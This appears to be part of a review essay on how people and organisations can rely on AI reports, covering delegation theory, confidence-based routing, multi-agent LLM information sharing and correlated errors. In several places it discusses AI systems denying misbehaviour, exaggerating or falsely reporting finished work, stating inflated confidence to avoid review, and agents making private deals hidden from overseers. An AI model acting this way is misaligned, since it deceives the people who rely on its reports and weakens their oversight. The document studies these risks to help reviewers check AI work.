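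Asking a model directly can also fail, as it did with the model trained to deny its misbehaviour in the study by Dietz and colleagues. Asking for honesty may not help much either. The models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested exaggerated even when the prompt said honesty was important, although the models sent only one short message and nobody questioned them about it.

Precise answers may be a worse guide with AI systems than they were in Istanbul. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. This was true even when the human experts had chosen the issue, researched it in advance, practised for hours and could win cash bonuses of £1,000. The AI systems' advantage seems to have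 come from giving more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match a system that had to reply at human speed and length.

Earlier findings are consistent with this. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a 2025 study by Hackenburg and others found that factual richness contributed more to AI systems' persuasiveness than personalisation or model size did. These results concern persuasion, which can use true statements as well as false ones, so they don't show that people are worse at detecting false reports from AI systems. But they give a reviewer reason to be careful with detail. A human sender may find it hard to invent exact figures and keep them consistent under questioning, while a model can produce a page of them in seconds. If the purchasing officer asks follow-up questions about clause 14, she may just get more arguments for the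 same wrong answer.

Recchia and colleagues found little sign that talking to a model helps people catch its errors. But those models presumably gave wrong answers because they lacked the right ones, which questioning could not have drawn out. A closer test would use a system that had skipped part of a task and reported finishing it. Some reviewers would only read the report, while others could also question the system, and researchers would compare how many in each group caught the false claim.

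In the meantime, the officer can ask an AI system the same question in several separate conversations, none of which contains the earlier answers. She can't do this with a person. If the answers conflict, she knows that something needs checking. Agreement is weaker evidence than it was in Valencia, where matching reports came from divisions with opposite interests, because two runs of the same model may share a misreading or a habit of overclaiming.

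She will probably learn more from questions whose answers she can check. If she asks whether the system read all forty attachments, it can just say yes again. She could pick one attachment, read a page of it and ask what that page says about exit fees. A wrong answer would give her good reason to distrust the original claim, but a right answer would be weaker evidence for it, because the system could have opened the file only after she asked.

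## Asking for a report or handing over the decision

Someone who can't check an adviser's report can let the adviser decide instead of asking for one, which economists call delegation. The adviser no longer has to convince anyone, but the person in charge must accept the adviser's choice. The theory and the first experiment below are about people. The later studies are about AI systems that decide the cases they are confident about and leave the rest to a person.

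### Why handing over can beat asking

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) showed that a decision-maker should let a better-informed adviser decide, rather than ask for his advice, unless their conflict of interest is too large compared with her uncertainty. In the example of the consultant who wants the purchasing officer to buy too many software licences, the table gives the officer's typical error, in licences, for different sizes of the consultant's bias.

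| Consultant's bias | She asks him | He decides | He decides, up to a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 | 10 | 10 (cap of 990) |
| 100 | 176 | 100 | 93 (cap of 900) |
| 200 | 247 | 200 | 171 (cap of 800) |
| 300 | 289 | 300 | 232 (cap of 700) |

These figures follow from Crawford and Sobel's model. If the consultant can credibly use n ranges, asking him leaves her with an average squared error of

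1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3,

while letting him decide leaves her with b². With two ranges, asking costs b² + 1/48, and with more ranges the second term alone exceeds b². So in this example she should hand over the decision whenever he could credibly tell her anything at all. She should even do so at biases between 250 and 289, where his advice would be worthless but his decisions would still beat her guess of 500.

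The last column is restricted delegation, in which the adviser may choose only from certain options. With a bias of 100 and a cap of 900, the consultant orders 100 too many when the hospital needs 800 or fewer, and can order only 900 when it needs more. The cap also makes delegation worthwhile at a bias of 300, where letting him order any amount would be worse than not consulting him.

A veto is less useful than a cap. Dessein found that keeping the right to reject the adviser's choice typically leaves the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because an adviser who fears a veto has to propose something the decision-maker will accept, which brings back some of the problems with relying on advice.

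### Where the result fails

Dessein's comparison assumes that the adviser knows everything relevant, so the decision-maker has no information he lacks. An officer who has read the contract herself, and is right 60% of the time, can't use her own reading if she hands over the decision. The number of options also matters. If the choice is only yes or no and she has no information of her own, the adviser will recommend whatever he would have chosen, so handing over the decision changes nothing if she would follow his recommendation.

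She may also be able to keep the decision but limit her options in advance. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) studied a decision-maker who can commit only to a limited set of options and chooses among them after hearing the adviser. Suppose the bias is 200 and she announces that she will order either 290 or 710 licences. The consultant then truthfully reveals whether the hospital needs more than 300, and her typical error falls from 247 to 198, slightly better than letting him decide. But once she has heard him, she would rather order 150 or 650, so she needs a way to hold herself to the list. Both numbers on the list are closer to what he wants than the orders she would prefer, as the paper shows they must be.

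An intermediary can also help. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a minister who hears a junior official only through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official's filtering makes it safer for the junior to be candid. For some degrees of conflict, the minister does better by listening this way than by delegating.

The consultant's bias was also the same in every case, and the officer knew it. Many advisers usually want what the officer wants but occasionally want something else, and only the adviser knows which cases those are.

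### Three states of shared interest and one of conflict

*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) tested this situation with 466 people at the University of Amsterdam, half playing managers and half playing workers. A worker saw which of four states applied, and somebody then had to choose project A, B or C. Each cell gives the manager's points and then the worker's.

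| State | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 and 80 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 100 and 100 | 0 and 0 |
| 3 | 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 | 100 and 100 |
| 4 (conflict) | 120 and 10 | 80 and 80 | 10 and 120 |

In the first three states, the manager and the worker want the same project. In the fourth, the conflict state, the manager wants A, the worker wants C, and B is a compromise. The conflict state came up 25%, 40% or 60% of the time, depending on the session, and the other three states were equally likely. Everyone knew these probabilities.

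A manager who delegated could limit the worker to certain projects. The next table shows what she could expect to earn if the worker cared only about his own points.

| Chance of conflict | Worker may choose anything | A or B only | A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 72.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| 40% | 60.0 | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| 60% | 43.3 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The best limits therefore get tighter as conflict becomes more likely. In the last column, the manager delegates no real choice and earns the same as they would by always choosing A without hearing from anyone.

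Asking is harder to analyse, because a worker in state 4 will pretend to be in state 3 if that gets him C. Suppose the chance of conflict is 25%. If every worker in state 4 said "3", a manager who heard "3" would average 55 points by choosing C and 60 by choosing A. She would choose A, and a worker who was in state 3 would get nothing for telling the truth. Delegating in effect commits her to accepting C, a promise she could not credibly make if she kept the decision. Dessein's result depends on this advantage.

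But a manager who keeps the decision can also be unpredictable. Suppose she follows the message "3" 7 times out of 11 and otherwise chooses A. A worker in the conflict state then expects 80 points from saying "3", the same as he gets from the compromise if he says "2", so he will sometimes say "2". In this equilibrium the manager earns 74.1 points, slightly more than the 72.5 from full delegation. Delegation cannot produce the same uncertainty, because a worker who decides for himself always knows which project he prefers. The theory therefore gives no clear prediction about which arrangement people should choose.

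### What workers said and managers believed

Participants played 20 rounds in which the manager decided after receiving a message and 20 in which she delegated the decision, with random partners. The results come from the last ten rounds of each type. Informativeness measures how closely messages tracked states, and influence measures how closely the chosen projects tracked messages. Both range from 0 to 1. The last two rows compare the manager's points with what she would have earned by always choosing A.

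| | 25% conflict | 40% conflict | 60% conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers open in the conflict state | 2% | 7% | 12% |
| Informativeness of messages | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Influence of messages | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Gain from asking | +23.0 | +9.6 | −3.5 |
| Gain from delegating | +21.2 | +0.9 | −9.5 |

"Open" is a generous measure because it includes workers who declined to say anything about the state or to recommend a project. The workers not counted as open lied or recommended a project that suited them better. In the other three states, workers almost always told the truth, so a manager most needed to know whether she was in one of those three states, but she could hardly ever tell from the messages.

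Workers who lied less in a separate task were not reliably more open in the conflict state. In that task, workers reported a number from 1 to 6 and earned more for higher reports, and 34% told the truth for every number. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think that even people who dislike lying may not mind an occasional lie in a relationship that is mostly honest. At a 40% chance of conflict, workers were open 15.7% of the time when they could only make statements about the state, compared with 2.5% when they could only recommend a project.

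With a 60% chance of conflict, standard theory predicts that messages will carry no information. They may have stayed informative because some managers took them at face value. A worker who truthfully reports state 2 gains if his manager trusts him and loses nothing if his manager doesn't. A few trusting managers can therefore keep many workers truthful in the states where their interests agree.

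### Whether the managers underused the messages

From the first column to the last, informativeness fell by a tenth and influence by almost half. The fall in influence doesn't necessarily mean that managers grew too suspicious. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof warn that influence only describes how far choices varied with messages, and a manager can lose points by letting a message sway her.

This happened where conflict was most likely. A manager who hears "2" should choose B only if the message is true more than two times in seven. With a 60% chance of conflict, the message is true less often than that if more than about 56% of workers in the conflict state say "2". Given what workers actually did, A was more often the better reply. But managers chose A after only 38% of these messages and nearly always chose B after the rest. On average they earned 3.5 points less than if they had read no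 messages, so the low figure of 0.41 accompanied misuse of the messages.

Managers underused workers' messages when their interests were closest. With a 25% chance of conflict, 54% of workers in the conflict state said "3". Nearly everyone in state 3 also said "3", so the message was true about 65% of the time. Following it was worth about 68 points, compared with about 42 for choosing A, yet managers followed it only half the time. Almost every worker with a reason to mislead the manager did so, but a manager who believed every message would still have gained about 30 points over always choosing A, compared with the average gain of 23.

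Part of the fall in influence also reflects a difference between two rounds of data collection. The researchers ran the 25% version in 2014 and the 60% version later, with a narrower choice of messages. They ran the 40% version in both rounds, and influence was 0.70 in the first and 0.61 in the second. Within the first round, influence fell from 0.75 in the 25% version to 0.70 in the 40% version. Within the second, it fell from 0.61 in the 40% version to 0.41 in the 60% version.

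### How managers limited their workers

When they had to delegate, managers allowed fewer projects as conflict became more likely.

| Projects allowed | 25% conflict | 40% conflict | 60% conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 66% | 14% | 13% |
| Two | 29% | 64% | 45% |
| One | 5% | 23% | 42% |

The most profitable limits were three, two and one. Managers adjusted their limits in the right direction, but by too little. At a 60% chance of conflict, most of them still left the worker a choice, and delegating earned them 9.5 points less than always choosing A would have. Workers rarely reciprocated, and when free to choose in the conflict state, they took C in about 75% to 87% of cases. They also rarely punished managers for restricting them, although other experiments have found that people resent such control.

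Asking earned clearly more points than delegating only when the probability of conflict was 40%. In the other two versions, the difference could be due to chance. Dessein's result assumes an adviser whose bias is known and constant, so these findings don't contradict it, but they show how much it depends on that assumption.

After those rounds, managers could choose between asking and delegating. They kept the decision in 63%, 65% and 71% of rounds as conflict became more likely, though this increase could be due to chance. In some sessions, they later had to choose between keeping the decision and letting the worker choose from all the options. Delegation then fell from 35% to 15% at a 40% chance of conflict, and from 29% to 6% at a 60% chance. Managers were much more willing to delegate when they could first rule out the worst option.

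A hospital could limit an AI system in the same way, for instance by letting it renew contracts but not end them. The hospital could instead let the system choose any option, but only in cases where it is confident.

### Letting an AI system decide when it is confident

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out such a rule, known as routing by confidence, and then tested it. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and about 65% of the statements were. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer. The AI system was GPT-4o without internet access.

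The confidence figures in this experiment came from the probabilities that GPT-4o assigned internally to "true" and "false" as its next word, not from a self-report. The researchers calibrated these probabilities against thousands of statements with known answers and told participants that the figures were calibrated.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing this probability. For each probability x, the researchers compared how often people were right with the larger of x and 1 − x, which is how often they would have been right by following the system. When the system was at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they knew or found information that the system lacked. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they were right less often than if they had followed it.

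A person who combined the two sources correctly would never do worse than the system, because she could always copy it. Handing over confident cases therefore improves results only because people use the reports badly. In Dessein's argument, the adviser's interests distort the report before the reader receives it, whereas GPT-4o's probabilities reached readers undistorted and the readers then made poor use of them.

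### Too sure of themselves

People can give a system too little weight because they doubt it or because they overrate their own judgment. In the second stage of the experiment, participants judged some statements with the system's probability and others without it, so the researchers could estimate how they combined it with their own view. The researchers concluded that participants responded to the system about as much as they should but treated their own impressions as far stronger evidence than they were. They calculated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting distrust of the system.

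The raw answers point the same way. Of the statements that first-stage participants called certainly false, 29% were true.

The radiologists in the earlier experiment seem to have made the other mistake, giving too little weight to the system's evidence. Their estimated weights were 0.26 on the system's evidence (b) and 0.87 on their own (d), compared with 0.8 and 1.6 for the fact-checkers. The correct value for both weights is 1. In the purchasing officer's case, where the right probability of yes was 73%, the fact-checkers' weights would give 61% and the radiologists' weights 50%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are open to advice but overrate themselves. This is only a guess, because there is just one experiment of each kind. The researchers had also not preregistered the analysis, which assumes that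 all participants combined the evidence by the same rule.

The two problems need different remedies. Overconfident reviewers would need to learn how often they themselves are wrong. Telling them how good the system is would do little, because they already respond to its quality about correctly.

Participants also made less effort when the system expressed certainty. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the system showed a probability of 100% than when it showed 50%. Seeing the probability made people's own impressions only about 0.1 percentage points less accurate overall, but 2.7 points less accurate for statements the system rated as probably false.

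### The rule and what it gained

The first-stage results implied that the system should decide when its probability is below 33% or above 69%, and that a person who can see the probability should decide the rest, a little under half of the statements. In the second stage, people judged statements under this rule and four alternatives. The table gives the share of right answers under each, with the system alone for comparison.

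| Arrangement | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People decide, without the system | 68.9% |
| People decide, seeing its probability | 72.3% |
| People decide, seeing one of three levels | 72.5% |
| System decides everything | 73.3% |
| System decides confident cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% |
| System decides confident cases, people decide the rest seeing its probability | 74.9% |

The rule gained 2.6 percentage points over showing people the probability every time, and 1.6 over letting the system decide everything. Almost all of the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the system. Showing people the probability for the cases they still decided added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. In those cases the probability was close to 50%, so it carried little information. The rule also cut the average time people spent per statement by more than half.

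The researchers also calculated how well a statistical procedure could do with both the system's probability and each participant's own estimate. It would have been right 75.3% of the time, barely better than the rule. For this task, at least, a more elaborate way of combining people's judgments with GPT-4o's could have improved accuracy by almost nothing.

The August 2026 version repeats the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, assuming that people would respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. Sol alone is right on 86.4% of the statements. The best rule still sends 13.9% of them to people but raises accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points, because people are barely more accurate than the model on most of those statements. If people made every decision while seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These figures probably understate Sol's accuracy, since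 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked by hand came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

The researchers had to ask Sol for a probability, as a user would. When they did the same with GPT-4o, its stated probabilities gave the right answer for 67.5% of the statements, compared with 73.3% for its internal probabilities and 66% for calling every statement true. A hospital that can only ask its system how sure it is may be routing by a much weaker signal. It also has to know where to set the cut-offs, and the researchers had thousands of labelled answers for that.

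### When confidence does not pick out the errors

Routing by confidence works only if the system is less confident on questions that it gets wrong and a person would get right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for such cases in 1,886 questions covering factual knowledge, reasoning, long documents and the detection of deception. The system was GPT-5-mini, and the people were volunteers from an online panel without special expertise.

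Xu and colleagues left out one set of questions that the system found too easy, used 40% of the remainder to choose the cut-offs, and measured the result on the other 952 questions. The system alone was right on 68.9% of them, and the majority answer of three people was right on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%. Its gain of 0.4 percentage points over the system alone is about four questions, and they say their study was far too small to detect an effect of that size.

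Perfect routing would have raised accuracy to about 78%, since the system was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of the questions. The system's stated confidence could not be used to identify those questions, because it was much the same for right and wrong answers. On the three sets about deception, its discrimination was about 0.50, no better than chance. A human reviewer had most to offer on these same sets, where people's overall accuracy came closest to the system's and was slightly higher on one.

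Helping the people didn't solve this. When they saw the system's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy on the 122 questions where it was least confident rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the system's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the system's answer was right. Where it was wrong, the rise was only 5.3 points, which could be chance. In another arrangement, the system split each question into smaller ones and passed the ones it was unsure about to people. This failed completely on the deception questions. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the system produced sub-questions about gardening, so nobody got to consider whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

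Specialists would probably have done better than the volunteers, and GPT-5-mini is a small model. But how useful a model's confidence is seems to depend on the kind of work. In a small test of two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, covering 2,004 decisions, low confidence was a useful warning in structured question answering but had little value in software tasks. With so few models and tests, the contrast is more trustworthy than the exact figures. The hospital's system both answers questions about contracts and carries out multi-step work on them, so a confidence cut-off that works for its answers may not work for its actions.

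None of these studies gave the system anything to gain from the routing. Under such a routing rule, a stated confidence of 95% also means that nobody will check the answer. If training has rewarded a system for finishing work without involving a person, it may have learned to state high confidence, much as the workers in Amsterdam almost never announced the conflict state. Researchers can limit the problem by using internal probabilities, as Agarwal and colleagues did, but many users can't access them.

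The officer can still check some of the cases she has handed over. Suppose the system decides every question on which it states at least 95% confidence, and a lawyer reviews a random sample of 60 of those answers. The lawyer should find about three errors or fewer if the stated confidence is accurate, and about twelve if only 80% of the answers are right. The sample has to come from the confident answers because no person would otherwise read them.

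## AI agents that each hold part of the information

Most of the studies so far involved a single AI system. The hospital could instead divide the forty attachments among several AI agents, let them exchange messages and ask for one joint answer. The agents would then rely on each other's reports, and the purchasing officer would rely on their joint answer. Language models fill every role in the team experiments below, and people appear later, when they read advice from several AI systems.

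### A choice that no agent can get right alone

Suppose the hospital group has to choose between suppliers A and B, and three agents have each read some of the files. All three know the same two points in A's favour. Each also knows one point in B's favour that the others don't. If every point counts equally, each agent sees A ahead by two to one, although B really leads by three to two. The agents would vote unanimously for A. Asking them how sure they are doesn't help, because they all have the same reason to prefer A. If only two of them mention their extra point, the suppliers are level on the points shared, so all three must mention theirs to show that B is ahead.

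Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus introduced it in 1985 in experiments with people. Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and overlook what only one member knows. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) turned the task into a test for language models called HiddenBench.

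In one of its tasks, four agents choose between three places of shelter. All of them know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy and there is a mudslide on its walking trails. One agent also knows that the river's level is just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a huge fire is blocking the truck. The right answer is North Hill, which also has a driveway. The river level looks harmless without the news about the dam, as does the truck without the news about the fire, so an agent has little reason to think its own fact is important.

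### What groups of language models do

The table shows how often people and models chose correctly. Agents did not know that the others had different facts.

| | Alone, with their own facts | After discussion | Alone, with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Fifteen models, 65 tasks | 8% to 22%, depending on the model | 30.1% | 80.7% |

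Through discussion, people recovered slightly more than half of what was missing, while the models on average recovered well under half. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion, still 31 points below its score with all the facts. GPT-5 Nano gained nothing. A model's score with all the facts did not reliably predict how well a group of its copies would do.

GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that it usually got right with all the facts and usually got wrong with just some of them. The 30.1% is therefore not an error rate for ordinary teamwork. Most of the models also date from 2025 or earlier.

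In the discussions, agents did not mention facts that only they held, and they agreed too soon, with messages such as "I agree—let's choose East Town". To find out whether the agents could combine the facts if they shared them, Li and colleagues made every agent's first message include everything it knew. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could therefore reason well enough once they had the facts.

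Asking agents to share their facts worked less well than forcing them to. On the original three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 36.7% when told that their information differed and 46.7% when told to share all of it. Neither longer discussions nor more agents solved the problem. Instructing one of the four agents to dissent roughly doubled GPT-4.1's score, to 49.2%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. These figures are rough because there were only three tasks, but a drop as large as Gemini's is unlikely to be noise.

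Agents did much better with a short fixed procedure. Each agent had to give one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong, then do this a second time. Before voting, it summarised the strongest evidence and any remaining uncertainty. GPT-4.1 scored 80.0% on the 18 tasks this way, though nobody told the agents that their facts differed.

These agents all had the same task, so unlike the senders in the two-party game between students, they had no reason to exaggerate or hide anything. Evidently, a group can lose information even when its members have no conflict of interest.

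### Passing on facts instead of opinions

The messages agents send each other matter a great deal. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) ran the HiddenBench tasks with groups of four copies of a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, and varied the form of their messages.

| What the four agents exchanged | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Messages on a common board | 36.9% |
| Answers and reasons, in a two-round debate | 68.8% |
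| The same in three rounds, with a hint that the facts were split | 84.1% |
| All the facts, with comments attached | 88.1% |
| Only the facts that each agent alone held | 95.9% |

In a debate, an agent draws a conclusion from partial facts, and the others adopt that conclusion although they needed the facts themselves. The fourth row is perhaps more worrying. In one recorded case, an agent that had every fact still chose wrongly because another agent's argument misled it. People who read persuasive explanations for false headlines made a similar mistake.

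Forwarding facts also used less computing than the two-round debate, about as much as six agents working separately. At least one of six separate agents would have been right on 65% of the tasks, so even a perfect judge choosing among their answers could not have matched the 95.9%. But the method assumes that an agent can tell which of its facts the others lack. An agent with forty long attachments might have to forward nearly everything, and the others would have to read it.

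He and colleagues also tried a stricter arrangement in which each agent could read only one message but could transfer that right to another agent. Groups were right 49.6% of the time without transfers and 67.7% with them. In about a third of the runs with transfers, one agent collected enough reading rights to see every fact and became a hub. Groups were right most often, 86.3% of the time, when the researchers appointed a hub in advance. They also used about half as much computing because the agents spent less on negotiating and waiting. Self-made hubs may be peculiar to this model, since four of the five others tested never formed one and the fifth did so in 4.5% of runs.

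On these tasks, then, an arrangement did well if it delivered the facts, whether to one agent or to all four. This depends on the agents sharing an aim. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents trade goods, each for its own gain, and varied what each knew about the other. When agents learned exactly how much the other valued each good, rather than just which it preferred, total gains fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol but rose from 72.1% to 85.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. An agent can use exact figures to find a good trade, but it can also use them to see how much more it could demand.

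### A manager among the agents

Developers often put a manager agent above the others and let it send their work back. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested how this power affects a report. Teams of a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager wrote market reports on 43 gaming laptops. Two teams covered each laptop, with the same models in the same roles. The manager could only comment in the flat team, but could order up to two revisions in the other.

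Five AI judges rated the flat teams' reports slightly higher, for instance 4.72 versus 4.62 out of 5 for usefulness. Two people compared 20 of the pairs, but their preferences did not confirm this. One preferred the flat team's report in 14 of 20 cases and the other in 7 of 19.

The change in wording is better established, because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The managed teams' reports had 5.0 hedges, such as "may" and "could", per 1,000 words, compared with 3.3 in the flat teams' reports. The first drafts did not differ in hedging, so the managed teams added the extra hedges during revision. Revision otherwise changed little, with a typical draft keeping 88% of the one before.

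Agachan and colleagues point out that counting hedges cannot separate justified doubt from evasion. But if an agent adds "may" just because it was told to revise, the word reflects the instruction rather than the evidence. A reader could not tell the difference, and people give much less weight to hedged answers.

They conclude that a manager should be able to order revisions only where it can verify the work. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The checkable part of the reports was the technical specifications, and 85 of the 86 reports had them all right, so a manager had almost nothing to correct.

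*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Hierarchical Game" in which managers can gain from their role, unlike the managers in the teams above. Five agents each receive 20 points a round and decide how many to put in a common pot, which grows by 60% before they share it equally. Each point contributed leaves its owner 0.68 points worse off and the group as a whole 0.6 points better off. Every five rounds the agents elect a manager, who sees how much each agent contributed and can reward or punish them. The agents can also send private messages.

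The table shows how often agents privately offered a deal, such as a reward for a vote, per 100 agent-rounds (an agent-round is one agent playing one round).

| Model | Unpaid manager | Manager paid 5 points a round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Five of the six models made such offers when they were paid a salary. Two of them also did so without one, so the salary started the practice in three. Grok's figure represents at most seven messages. Each arrangement had at most five games, all with older models, and the prompt told every agent to maximise its own earnings. Like the exaggeration in the cheap talk game, the offers show how models pursue an aim they are given.

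Seyedin and colleagues also credit managers with making Grok cooperate, because it contributed to the pot in 16% of rounds without a manager and in every round with one. But agents in the groups with managers could also talk to each other, and in a separate test talking alone raised Grok's rate to 95%. Managers didn't make announcements reliable either, since 13% to 33% of promised contributions in groups of Qwen agents still didn't match what the agent gave. A person who followed only the public messages would have seen those promises but none of the private deals.

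### Doubts that do not reach the reader

Suppose the hospital group can leave its supplier only if all three of its contracts allow it, and three agents have each read a different contract. Two are 95% sure that their contracts allow it. The third is 60% sure, because it could not open one attachment. A summarising agent tells head office that all three found a right to leave, with an average confidence of 83%.

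The summary is accurate, but if the three figures are calibrated and the errors independent, the chance that all three contracts allow an exit is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60, or 54%. The summary also doesn't show which contract to check. If a lawyer opened the missing attachment and confirmed that this contract allows an exit, the chance would rise to 90%.

The hidden profile results suggest how such a doubt could get lost. Only one agent has it, and groups of models tended to settle on information that several agents shared. Summaries also can't restore information that no agent has stated. When Li and colleagues added a "secretary" that summarised the discussion after each round, GPT-4.1 scored only 24.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 71.3%, well below their scores when every agent had to disclose everything. However, that test concerned missing facts, not stated doubts that a summary left out. The literature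 search did not cover experiments that follow a stated doubt through a chain of summaries, so how often summaries omit such doubts remains open here.

Head office could ask for each agent's own statement of what it is still unsure about, along with the summary. The successful procedure in HiddenBench made agents write something similar before they voted. These statements would be most useful if they gave a reason somebody can check, such as the attachment that would not open, because a "may" with no reason given could be left over from a revision.

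### What agreement is worth

Head office might be reassured when several agents give the same answer. Suppose three human advisers each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their errors independently. They are all right 51.2% of the time and all wrong 0.8% of the time, so when they all agree, they are right 98.5% of the time.

Now suppose the advisers are three copies of one model, and on 10% of questions a shared flaw, such as misreading a common type of clause, makes all three wrong. On the other 90% they err independently and each is right 88.9% of the time, which keeps each adviser's overall accuracy at 80%. All three are then right on 63.2% of questions and all three are wrong on 10.1%, so a unanimous answer is right 86% of the time.

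| Number of advisers, all agreeing | Independent people | Copies with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 86% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 83% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 73% |

Adding copies eventually makes unanimity worse evidence than a single answer. On ordinary questions, each extra copy is another chance for a mistake that breaks the agreement, but on the flawed questions the copies always agree. A larger share of the unanimous answers therefore comes from the flaw as copies are added. A majority vote doesn't have this problem, but its accuracy can't exceed 90%, however many copies vote.

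The 10% is invented, and the real share will depend on the model and the questions. People who trained at the same place can share errors too. He et al. say that a vote among copies soon stops improving because the copies' errors are correlated. Discussion among the copies doesn't remove these errors. On a set of difficult science questions that every agent could see in full, four copies that debated did not reliably beat one working alone.

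### People with several AI advisers

People seem to give agreement between AI assessments more weight than it deserves. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. Half saw only the model's overall verdict. The other half also saw two separate verdicts from the same model, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed.

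| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| **The two agreed** | | |
| Followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **The two conflicted** | | |
| Followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing the agreement made people more willing to follow the advice, including when it was wrong. Agreement is often a sign that advice is right, and participants had no way of knowing that it wasn't one here. Showing the conflict had no effect (lower half of the table), which is odd because if agreement is a reason to trust the advice more, conflict must be a reason to trust it less. Participants may have assumed that the overall verdict had already resolved the conflict. Mishra and colleagues also cite a finding that people treat agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation, even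 after a warning that only independent support should count.

People did respond to disagreement when they had more advisers. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports experiments with 348 people in Japan. In the main experiment, 260 people predicted strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five AI systems and could change their answers. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. The table shows how often people switched to the advice, or to the majority view of five advisers, after first disagreeing with it.

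| | One adviser | Five to none | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 43% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

If the advisers were independent, opposing votes would cancel out, so a three-to-two majority would be worth as much as one adviser and a four-to-one majority as much as three who agree. People followed the three-to-two majority less often than a lone adviser, and on two of the three tasks they followed the four-to-one majority about as often as a lone adviser. By that standard, people seem to have relied too little on the majorities, and Tsuchiya and Baba think that a near-even split confused them. But the advisers were all models that had learned from the same 500 cases, so their votes were not independent. The cases that divided them were probably also harder, and if so, the majority deserved less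 trust.

Unanimous panels could also lead people to abandon correct answers. In the income task with three advisers, people who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, compared with 60% when one of the three agreed with them. Following a unanimous panel still helped on average, because such panels were usually right. People with three advisers did better than people with one on income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating, but not detectably on reoffending. Having five advisers was not reliably better than having one, although groups of about 30 people are too small to rule out a gain of a few points.

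A hospital could also have several people review the agents' work. The literature search did not cover experiments on oversight split among human reviewers, but the arithmetic of shared errors applies to people too. If two officers approve the exit after reading the same summary, neither could have noticed the attachment the summary left out. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if one of them had read the three agents' own reports instead.
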